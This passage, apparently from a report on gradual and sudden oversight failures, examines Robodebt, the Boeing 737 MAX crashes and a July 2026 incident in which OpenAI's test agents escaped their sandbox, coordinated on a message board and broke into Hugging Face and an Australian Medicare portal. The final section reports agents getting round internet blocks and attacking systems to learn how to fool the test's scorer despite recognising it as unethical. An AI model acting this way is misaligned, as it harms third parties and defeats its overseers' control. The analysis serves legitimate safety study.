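A compliance officer who phoned the woman in the example would soon have learned that she stopped working in December. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human staff, who can notice when something is wrong and object to it. Robodebt removed staff from the step where they were most likely to notice a problem.

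Robodebt also saved less labour than planned. The Attorney-General's Department records that the online part of the system failed so badly that Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to answer enquiries. Those workers dealt with people after the letters had gone out, when it was too late to decide whether a letter should be sent. The Royal Commission later recommended that managers consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and respond to their feedback.

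### Legal advice that Cabinet did not see

In June 2014, Human Services staff wrote that the law did not prevent averaging. They had misread a provision that allowed it only in specific circumstances. Two of the officials behind the idea also believed that the department had "always" used averaging to calculate debts, which resembles what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

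Late in 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 a colleague advised strongly against the plan. Human Services then circulated a new draft of its brief for ministers that no longer mentioned averaging or the need to change the law. Social Services restored the legal warning. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed a version that said the plan would need legislation.

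By 3 March 2015, the proposal for Cabinet stated that the plan needed no legislative change and would not alter how the department assessed income. It did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission, in a passage that Beach reproduces, found that Morrison knew the plan still involved averaging and that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared.

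Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), cleared four of them, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had acted corruptly by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal.

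The lawyers had identified the problem months before the first letter went out. Their advice did not stop the scheme because the people who wanted it also controlled how the scheme was presented to Cabinet.

### Tribunal rulings

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Murphy counted about 29 rulings up to 30 May 2017 that rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The government continued the scheme and did not appeal to a court that could have settled the question for everyone.

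The government had little incentive to appeal against the tribunal's rulings, because losing at the tribunal meant losing one debt, while losing in court might have ended the entire scheme. Quietly accepting each loss was safer, provided that most recipients never challenged their debts. To win, a recipient had to doubt an official letter, find out about the tribunal and make a case, often while short of money. The 29 rulings were very few compared with the 433,000 people who eventually received unlawful demands.

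The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish welfare rulings with significant legal conclusions, including those made at the first stage of appeal. It also recommended that departments bring such rulings to senior officials' attention. Publication would have let the next recipient, or a legal aid lawyer, cite the earlier cases, though it would not have forced the department to follow them.

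### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, received 331 complaints about the scheme between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. It opened an investigation in January 2017, and Human Services paused the system that month to make improvements.

In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2017) criticised the system's usability and transparency, and the department's planning and testing. But the Ombudsman also considered the software "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). The software could do so only if recipients supplied full fortnightly figures or had steady earnings. Otherwise, the debt could be wrong even when the arithmetic was correct.

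Later accounts differ on what the Ombudsman's report concluded about the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission writes that the Ombudsman found the scheme consistent with legislation. In extracts published by The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission criticised the report for being unclear and for abstaining from comment. The acting Ombudsman had left out a draft passage on legality. The scheme resumed, and its supporters could cite the investigation in its defence. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good".

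The Ombudsman had also received false information. According to the Royal Commission, Social Services gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but said the proposal had since changed. It withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal had not changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the investigation. It did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

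Human Services avoided another source of criticism by never taking delivery of a report it had hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to write. Meanwhile, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, defended the scheme in public. The Royal Commission found that he abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

In April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations it had made two years earlier. These concerned usability, transparency and fairness, so a department could carry out all eight and still run an unlawful scheme.

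### How the scheme ended

In September 2019 the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, told it that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. Lawyers for recipients started a class action on 19 November. On 27 November, in a separate test case brought by Deanna Amato, the government agreed that her debt was invalid. It announced refunds in May 2020 and settled the class action for $112 million in 2021.

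When Murphy approved that settlement, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen, and which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

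In June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including up to $475 million in compensation. People can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a false debt had materially contributed to the death. Beach noted many documented deaths connected with the scheme.

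The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the two settlements and the $1.763 billion in withdrawn debts, so it appears to include about $1 billion that the government never collected. In 2015 the government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

### Four forms of gradual institutional change

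Political scientists have names for the ways institutions change without an obvious break. Jacob Hacker drew attention to one, which he called drift, in his 2004 work on American social policy. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described several forms of gradual change in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen identified four in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010).

| Form | How the institution changes | Closest match in Robodebt |
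|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Automatic notices replaced review by staff |
| Layering | People add new rules on top of old ones | Human Services added averaging to its existing data-matching |
| Drift | Rules stay the same while circumstances change their effect | None, because officials changed the process deliberately |
| Conversion | People put existing rules to a new use | Human Services used its power to recover overpayments to demand unproven debts |

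People often use "institutional drift" loosely, for any slow change in what an institution does while its stated rules or purpose stay the same. Robodebt fits that broad meaning, because the law continued to require officials to use fortnightly income. It does not fit Hacker's narrower meaning. A common example of drift in his sense is a minimum wage that legislators leave unchanged while prices rise, so that it loses value without anyone rewriting a rule or changing how officials apply it.

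Of Mahoney and Thelen's types of gradual institutional change, conversion fits Robodebt best. They expect it where officials have a lot of discretion in applying a rule and opponents have little power to block a change. Parliament could have refused to change the income test, but the plan's proponents avoided asking it by telling Cabinet that no legislation was needed. This left opponents with less power in practice than they had formally.

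The match is still imperfect. Conversion usually exploits ambiguity in a rule, but there was little ambiguity here. The 2014 legal advice was cautiously worded, but Wilson later agreed that the advice she received in January 2015 was unequivocal. The four forms also describe how rules and practices change, without specifically covering officials who mislead a Cabinet or an investigator.

The timing also complicates the description of Robodebt as a gradual failure. The idea went from an internal memo to Cabinet approval in about nine months, which is quick for a large government programme, and correcting it took more than four years. The harm built up gradually, through hundreds of thousands of letters that could each pass for an ordinary administrative mistake, but the department had two warning signs, the legal advice and the 95% result, before the scheme began.

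### What better software could have prevented

A better program could have used the average only to choose which files a person should review, as the department had done before, or created a debt only with evidence of income in each fortnight. Either design would have protected the woman in the example. Simple controls were also missing. Elea Wurth of Deloitte, whom the Royal Commission engaged to examine the exchange of data with the tax office, found a lack of proper governance and risk management, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

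More advanced AI would not have solved the main problem on its own. A machine-learning model might have estimated fortnightly earnings more accurately, for instance by learning that students tend to work in the summer, but the result would still have been an estimate, and the law required a person's actual earnings. Someone had to obtain those figures, which were on payslips and in employers' records.

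Intent alignment would not have helped either, because the software did what Human Services wanted. An AI system that warned its operators about the law would have repeated what lawyers at Social Services had already told them. Planting errors to see whether staff noticed them would also have added little, since the department already knew that averaging usually produced a different debt from manual calculation.

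The safer designs were also less attractive to the people commissioning the system. Averaging let the department plan hundreds of thousands of reviews without asking employers for details of each person's pay. Requiring those details would have produced fewer debts and needed more staff. Engineers could have built such a program, but someone with authority over the budget would have had to accept smaller savings.

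### What only stronger oversight could have done

Several recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme address points where information stopped being passed on. New budget proposals would have to state whether they need a change in the law, and any legal advice on that question would go to Cabinet with them. If ministers had received the 2014 advice in March 2015, they could still have approved the scheme, but they would have known about the objection.

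The Royal Commission also recommended that departments publish the rules behind automated decisions, and that the government consider a body to audit them. Publication would have let any welfare lawyer work through an example like the one above. An auditor could have examined the software whether or not anyone called it AI, which matters because legislation aimed at AI, such as the EU's duties on public bodies, may not cover a system this simple.

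However, the recommendation lists technical performance, fairness, bias and usability as the auditor's subjects and does not mention lawfulness. The Ombudsman's recommendations had a similar gap. An auditor with this remit could have made the letters clearer and the website easier to use while the debts remained invalid.

Oversight bodies also needed a way to stop the scheme or have a court rule on it. If an independent body had been able to bring a test case after the tribunal rulings of early 2017, the scheme might have ended more than two years sooner. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. That would protect people who object, but not those who pay because they trust the debt letter.

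According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission proposed a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman's investigations, but an official willing to mislead an investigator might ignore that duty. It also proposed a stronger power to obtain documents directly. This would depend less on officials' honesty, because the instructions that revealed the truth about the 2014 advice were in the department's files.

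## The Boeing 737 MAX: slow decline in oversight before sudden crashes

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Robodebt harmed people over several years, whereas each crash took only minutes. But investigators traced both crashes to decisions that Boeing and its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had made over several years. If one failure can develop slowly and cause harm suddenly, it may make little sense to assign gradual and sudden failures to different researchers and regulators.

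Two inquiries supply most of the evidence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of specialists from the FAA, nine other aviation authorities and NASA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote it and its tone is harsh, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

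### What the software did

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and placed them differently, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

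A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The 737 has a sensor on each side of its body to measure this angle. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used only one of the two sensors, so a single fault could make it push the nose down in normal flight. After the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could act again.

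Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem and use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. Boeing had never told American Airlines pilots that MCAS existed, but at a meeting after the first crash, a Boeing official told them that a single fault could not defeat the design, because the trained pilot was part of the system.

### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a refurbished sensor that a mechanic had just fitted. The sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out what was happening and told the crew to use the switches, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

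A different crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it amid confusing alarms. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises their report as finding that Boeing set the events in motion, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. According to AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019), these included poor teamwork in the cockpit, a miscalibrated sensor and missing records of earlier faults.

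Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had no known technical problems when it left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Its left sensor began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

The pilots had only minutes to respond, while Boeing had almost six years between a simulator test that revealed the problem and the first crash. In that test, in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds.

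### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave it more power to move the stabiliser at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet FAA requirements on its behaviour near a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says MCAS grew from a "relatively benign" system into "a much more aggressive" one. Aircraft fly slowly just after take-off, when pilots have the least height in which to recover.

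Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the House committee that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly.

Others at Boeing did know of the risks. In 2015, an employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fought the system and ended up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

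### Information that did not reach the FAA or pilots

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as effectively auditing its own design, because these representatives still work for the manufacturer. In a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. At least four representatives knew about the simulator test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

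The pressure was commercial. Airbus was selling a rival aircraft, the A320neo, and Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX cheaply. In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million.

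Boeing therefore had a reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. In 2013 its staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives agreed to this. Within hours of the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

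The technical review found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX, according to Insurance Journal (2019). It also found that the FAA's "limited involvement" left the agency unable to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

This evidence shows that oversight was weak, but it is less clear that it had steadily declined, because a survey taken once can't show a trend. The House committee notes that an investigation of battery fires on Boeing's 787, completed in 2014, had already found inadequate testing and lax FAA oversight. That suggests the FAA had failed to correct a weakness for years.

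The evidence for slow change is stronger in how the FAA certifies new versions of old aircraft. Its rule lets manufacturers skip assessing parts of a design that a change does not affect. The technical review found that this worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effect. As the changes accumulated, the same approach protected passengers less well, which is closer to Hacker's narrow meaning of drift than anything in Robodebt.

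### The FAA's risk estimate between the crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a stabiliser that moved on its own. The FAA mentioned MCAS in a draft of the order but deleted the reference. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that, even with this order, the fault would cause more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths unless Boeing repaired the software. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, with one pilot in 100 failing to respond correctly.

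The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, which it expected by July 2019. The wait might have seemed tolerable, judging by a rough calculation. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would mean about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines had 387 of the aircraft by March 2019. Flying that many for the seven months from December to July would have added up to about 226 aircraft-years, which gives roughly a one in 40 chance of another crash.

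The result depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If half of them failed to respond correctly instead of one in 100, the expected number of crashes in those seven months would be about 1.2. Two Lion Air crews had encountered the fault on consecutive days. One needed help from a third pilot, and the other crashed. These flights gave little support to a 99% success rate, although two flights are a tiny sample and the FAA had since reminded pilots what to do. The FAA apparently did not know about Boeing's simulator test.

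It is also unclear who saw the estimate. FAA staff presented it to a review board in Seattle, but Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the House committee a year later that he was not familiar with its details. The FAA refused to say which senior leaders knew about it. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes.

After the second crash, China, Britain and many other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA said it lacked the data to justify grounding. On 13 March, Boeing showed the agency that the two flights had followed similar paths and that wreckage indicated MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon.

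### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them. These technologies are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one event follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are common.

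Some features of the MAX crashes fit this account. A false reading from one sensor could also cause warnings about airspeed and altitude, so pilots had to make sense of several apparent problems while the nose was dropping. Perrow also warned that safety features can create new ways to fail, and Boeing had strengthened MCAS to satisfy a safety requirement.

However, Perrow distinguished accidents caused by unforeseen combinations of faults from those caused by one part failing with predictable effects. Boeing's staff had identified the dangers of both relying on one sensor and repeated activation. Calling the crashes unavoidable would excuse the people who could have acted on those warnings.

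### Vaughan and the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket after rubber seals failed in cold weather. Similar seals had been damaged on earlier flights, but each shuttle had returned safely. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them.

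In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan concluded that most of those involved had not knowingly broken the rules. NASA and its contractor had examined the damage after each flight, judged it acceptable and used that judgement as the starting point for the next decision. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because earlier ones did no visible harm.

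The clearest parallel at Boeing is a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but planned to delay the fix until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the defect. Each uneventful flight could have made the delay seem more reasonable.

Vaughan's theory explains less about MCAS itself. The MAX had carried passengers for only 17 months before the first crash, which left little time for a record of safe flights to reassure anyone. And the plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system was a deliberate attempt to avoid scrutiny, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied mostly believed they were following proper procedure.

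### Rasmussen's boundary of safe operation

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen put more weight on money and effort. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he described work as taking place inside three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff save effort to avoid overload. Both tend to move work towards the safety boundary, which is usually hard to see until someone crosses it.

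Rasmussen also explained why nobody may notice the movement. Safety depends on several layers of protection, and different people look after each one. Anyone who weakens a layer can reasonably think the others will hold.

Engineers at Boeing could accept a single sensor because they expected pilots to respond, and the people responsible for training could leave MCAS out of the manual because they expected it to activate very rarely. The FAA could limit its involvement because it expected Boeing's representatives to report problems. Rasmussen's model fits the case best of the three because it connects the commercial pressure to these separate decisions, although the people who withheld information are still responsible for doing so.

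### Where the remedies conflict

The three theories lead to different advice about what to change first.

| Theory | Source of the danger | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | Complex systems that leave little time to respond | Make them simpler and slower, or do without them |
| Vaughan | A safety standard that shifts as people get used to departures | Bring in outsiders and make each departure face a fresh challenge |
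| Rasmussen | Pressure to save money and effort | Make the safety boundary visible and help people stay inside it |

A second sensor would probably have prevented both crashes, but software that compares two sensors adds complexity and cannot always determine which is correct when their readings differ. Perrow's argument supports designing an aircraft that does not need MCAS. The technical review went some way towards this by recommending criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety features and needs a new certificate.

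Outside reviewers of the kind Vaughan proposes might have questioned the decision to rely on pilots. But they would have needed access to Boeing's internal records, because the company's submissions to the FAA did not include the simulator result.

Rasmussen warned that an organisation under pressure tends to use up extra safety margin, so he wanted people to see how close they were to the boundary of safe operation. The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes came close to making that boundary visible, but the MAX kept flying. This suggests that a visible boundary is not enough unless someone has a duty to act when the organisation reaches it.

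### The software repair and the 2020 law

In November 2018 a Boeing official expected the software fix to take perhaps six weeks, but the FAA did not allow the MAX to fly again until November 2020. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated activation as the second. The new software compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ too much. It can act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it with their controls. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had tried hard to avoid.

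The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and forbids them from interfering with their authorised representatives. The FAA must approve these representatives, and it must check assumptions about pilot behaviour before it delegates decisions about critical new features. Large manufacturers must also have a formal safety management system.

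Engineers could test the repair in a simulator and in flight, and it would have prevented both crashes even if the FAA's oversight had stayed weak. The law might also have prevented them, by bringing the redesign and the simulator test to the FAA's attention. So the two responses are separable even though the failure was both gradual and sudden. The repair removes one known danger. The law is meant to help people find unknown ones, and it may take years to tell whether the law works.

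Commercial pressure also affected the reform. The law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had two more versions of the MAX that would miss this deadline. Congress exempted them, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The plug was a panel filling an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded the work, so no inspector checked it afterwards. In 2025 the board blamed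 Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and supervise its factory workers, and said that ineffective FAA enforcement had contributed.

MCAS had nothing to do with the accident, so the software repair could not have prevented it. The accident is also weak evidence against the 2020 law, which dealt mainly with how the FAA certifies designs and less with how Boeing assembles aircraft. One set of missing bolts is not enough to prove that a whole organisation is unsafe.

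In June 2018, four months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the same factory, had already written to the head of the 737 programme to warn that production pressure was damaging quality. He said he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson testified to the House committee that he told the manager the military would stop production in such circumstances, and that the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing continued to increase production.

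An expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and other staff still viewed its safety culture differently. This finding and Pierson's warning suggest that Boeing had fixed MCAS more thoroughly than its response to bad news.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers had written, so once investigators understood the fault, Boeing could change the rules and test the result. Nobody wrote the individual steps that OpenAI's agents took in their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and retraining a model to prevent one kind of behaviour can change its other behaviour. A developer may therefore be less sure that a repair has worked.

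Flying is also so safe that a new danger stands out. According to the technical review, the worldwide average is one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, so two similar crashes of a new model within five months were highly unusual. Flight recorders and wreckage helped investigators connect the two crashes, whereas an AI system that wrongly refuses loans leaves no wreckage to compare.

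Regulators could also ground every MAX within days because airlines owned all 387 of them and could use other aircraft. A government would find it much harder to recall an AI model that people had copied onto their own computers, or that hospitals and banks could no longer work without. For AI of this kind, waiting for two accidents to reveal a pattern could do far more harm than it did in aviation.

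## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data and code. An agent is an AI model that works on a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody at OpenAI had told these agents to attack anyone. The attack is the clearest recent example of a sudden failure that depended on what advanced AI can do. It was over before OpenAI knew about it, although some OpenAI staff had noticed similar behaviour in May.

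Two reports from 26 August supply most of the evidence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reconstructs events from the company's own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

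### From the attack to containment

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The company intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

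Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers Hugging Face's announcement, and the blogger Dubach summarises Hugging Face's timeline.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up the message board that they later use in the attack |
| 11 | Agents enter the systems that run Hugging Face's live service |
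| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent attacked it, without knowing whose |
| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents inside the company's own systems, and they begin stopping the test |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test completely |
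| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model behind most of the attack |

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's staff did not stop any of this activity. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the METR investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI began responding six days later, after agents had broken into part of its own network. That intrusion played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

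The known damage was limited. The agents copied four private collections of code and some internal data. Hugging Face could replace the stolen passwords but could not undo the copying. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. A hostile attacker with the same access could have done much more harm.

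### The motive

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is commercially available.

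Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the automated scorer worked than in the answers to the test, which early reports said they wanted. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

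In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected the research into cheating to help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, according to an extract on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

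This was a failure of intent alignment, unlike Robodebt, where the software did what its operator wanted. The agents' instructions were to use only one specified weakness in each program, and OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The behaviour resembles Christiano's slow story more than his sudden one, because OpenAI used the test score as a proxy for skill and the agents pursued the score. Neither investigation found that they were seeking influence for its own sake. Christiano expected this kind of failure to build up across society, but here it led to a break-in within days.

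The finding about motive is tentative. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its mistakes, worried that its summaries were too charitable, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its staff knew about some of them at the time and discovered others only afterwards.

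| What happened | When | When OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in training began leaving messages for one another | 12 May | A team saw some of this activity around 26 May |
| Agents got round the block on internet access | 26 May | The same team saw instances of it at about that time |
| An agent entered an Australian government health portal | 18 June | August |
| Agents took administrator control of a shared service in the research network | 26 June | 5 July |
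| Agents scanned the research network | 27 June | The same day |
| Agents cheated more often as training went on | Before July | After the attack |

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the scanning. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' heavy activity crashed the service, and staff then discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the service offline, fixed the weakness and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents found another way to the internet less than two days after the repaired service came back.

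OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognize the message board's significance at the time. This mattered because the board was also affecting what the next agents learned. OpenAI had trained the persistent research model during the weeks when agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In July, agents running on that model set up a new board.

The company had also seen trouble of this kind in a model that could work towards a goal for long periods, and it had paused internal use of that model. OpenAI explained in a July post that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI did not say in its technical report whether this model was related to the one behind the attack, but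 the company had seen at least one model's persistence, a useful quality in solving hard problems, lead it past its restrictions.

So the harm was sudden, but the failure had developed over weeks. A team at OpenAI saw agents on the internet around 26 May, about 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the June alert came 14 days before the break-in. The earlier episodes had caused no obvious harm, which may have made each new one easier to accept, as in Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. Unlike the bank's customers or the people who received Robodebt letters, the people who could see this problem could also have ended it by switching off a test.

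### The Medicare portal

One warning sign came to light too late to help. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents that a minister gave to parliament.

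The break-in happened early on 19 June Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to 18 June. The portal holds non-sensitive statistics, and Albanese said there was no evidence the agent had reached personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

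After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare break-in. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the break-in. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws, which staff check once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days later.

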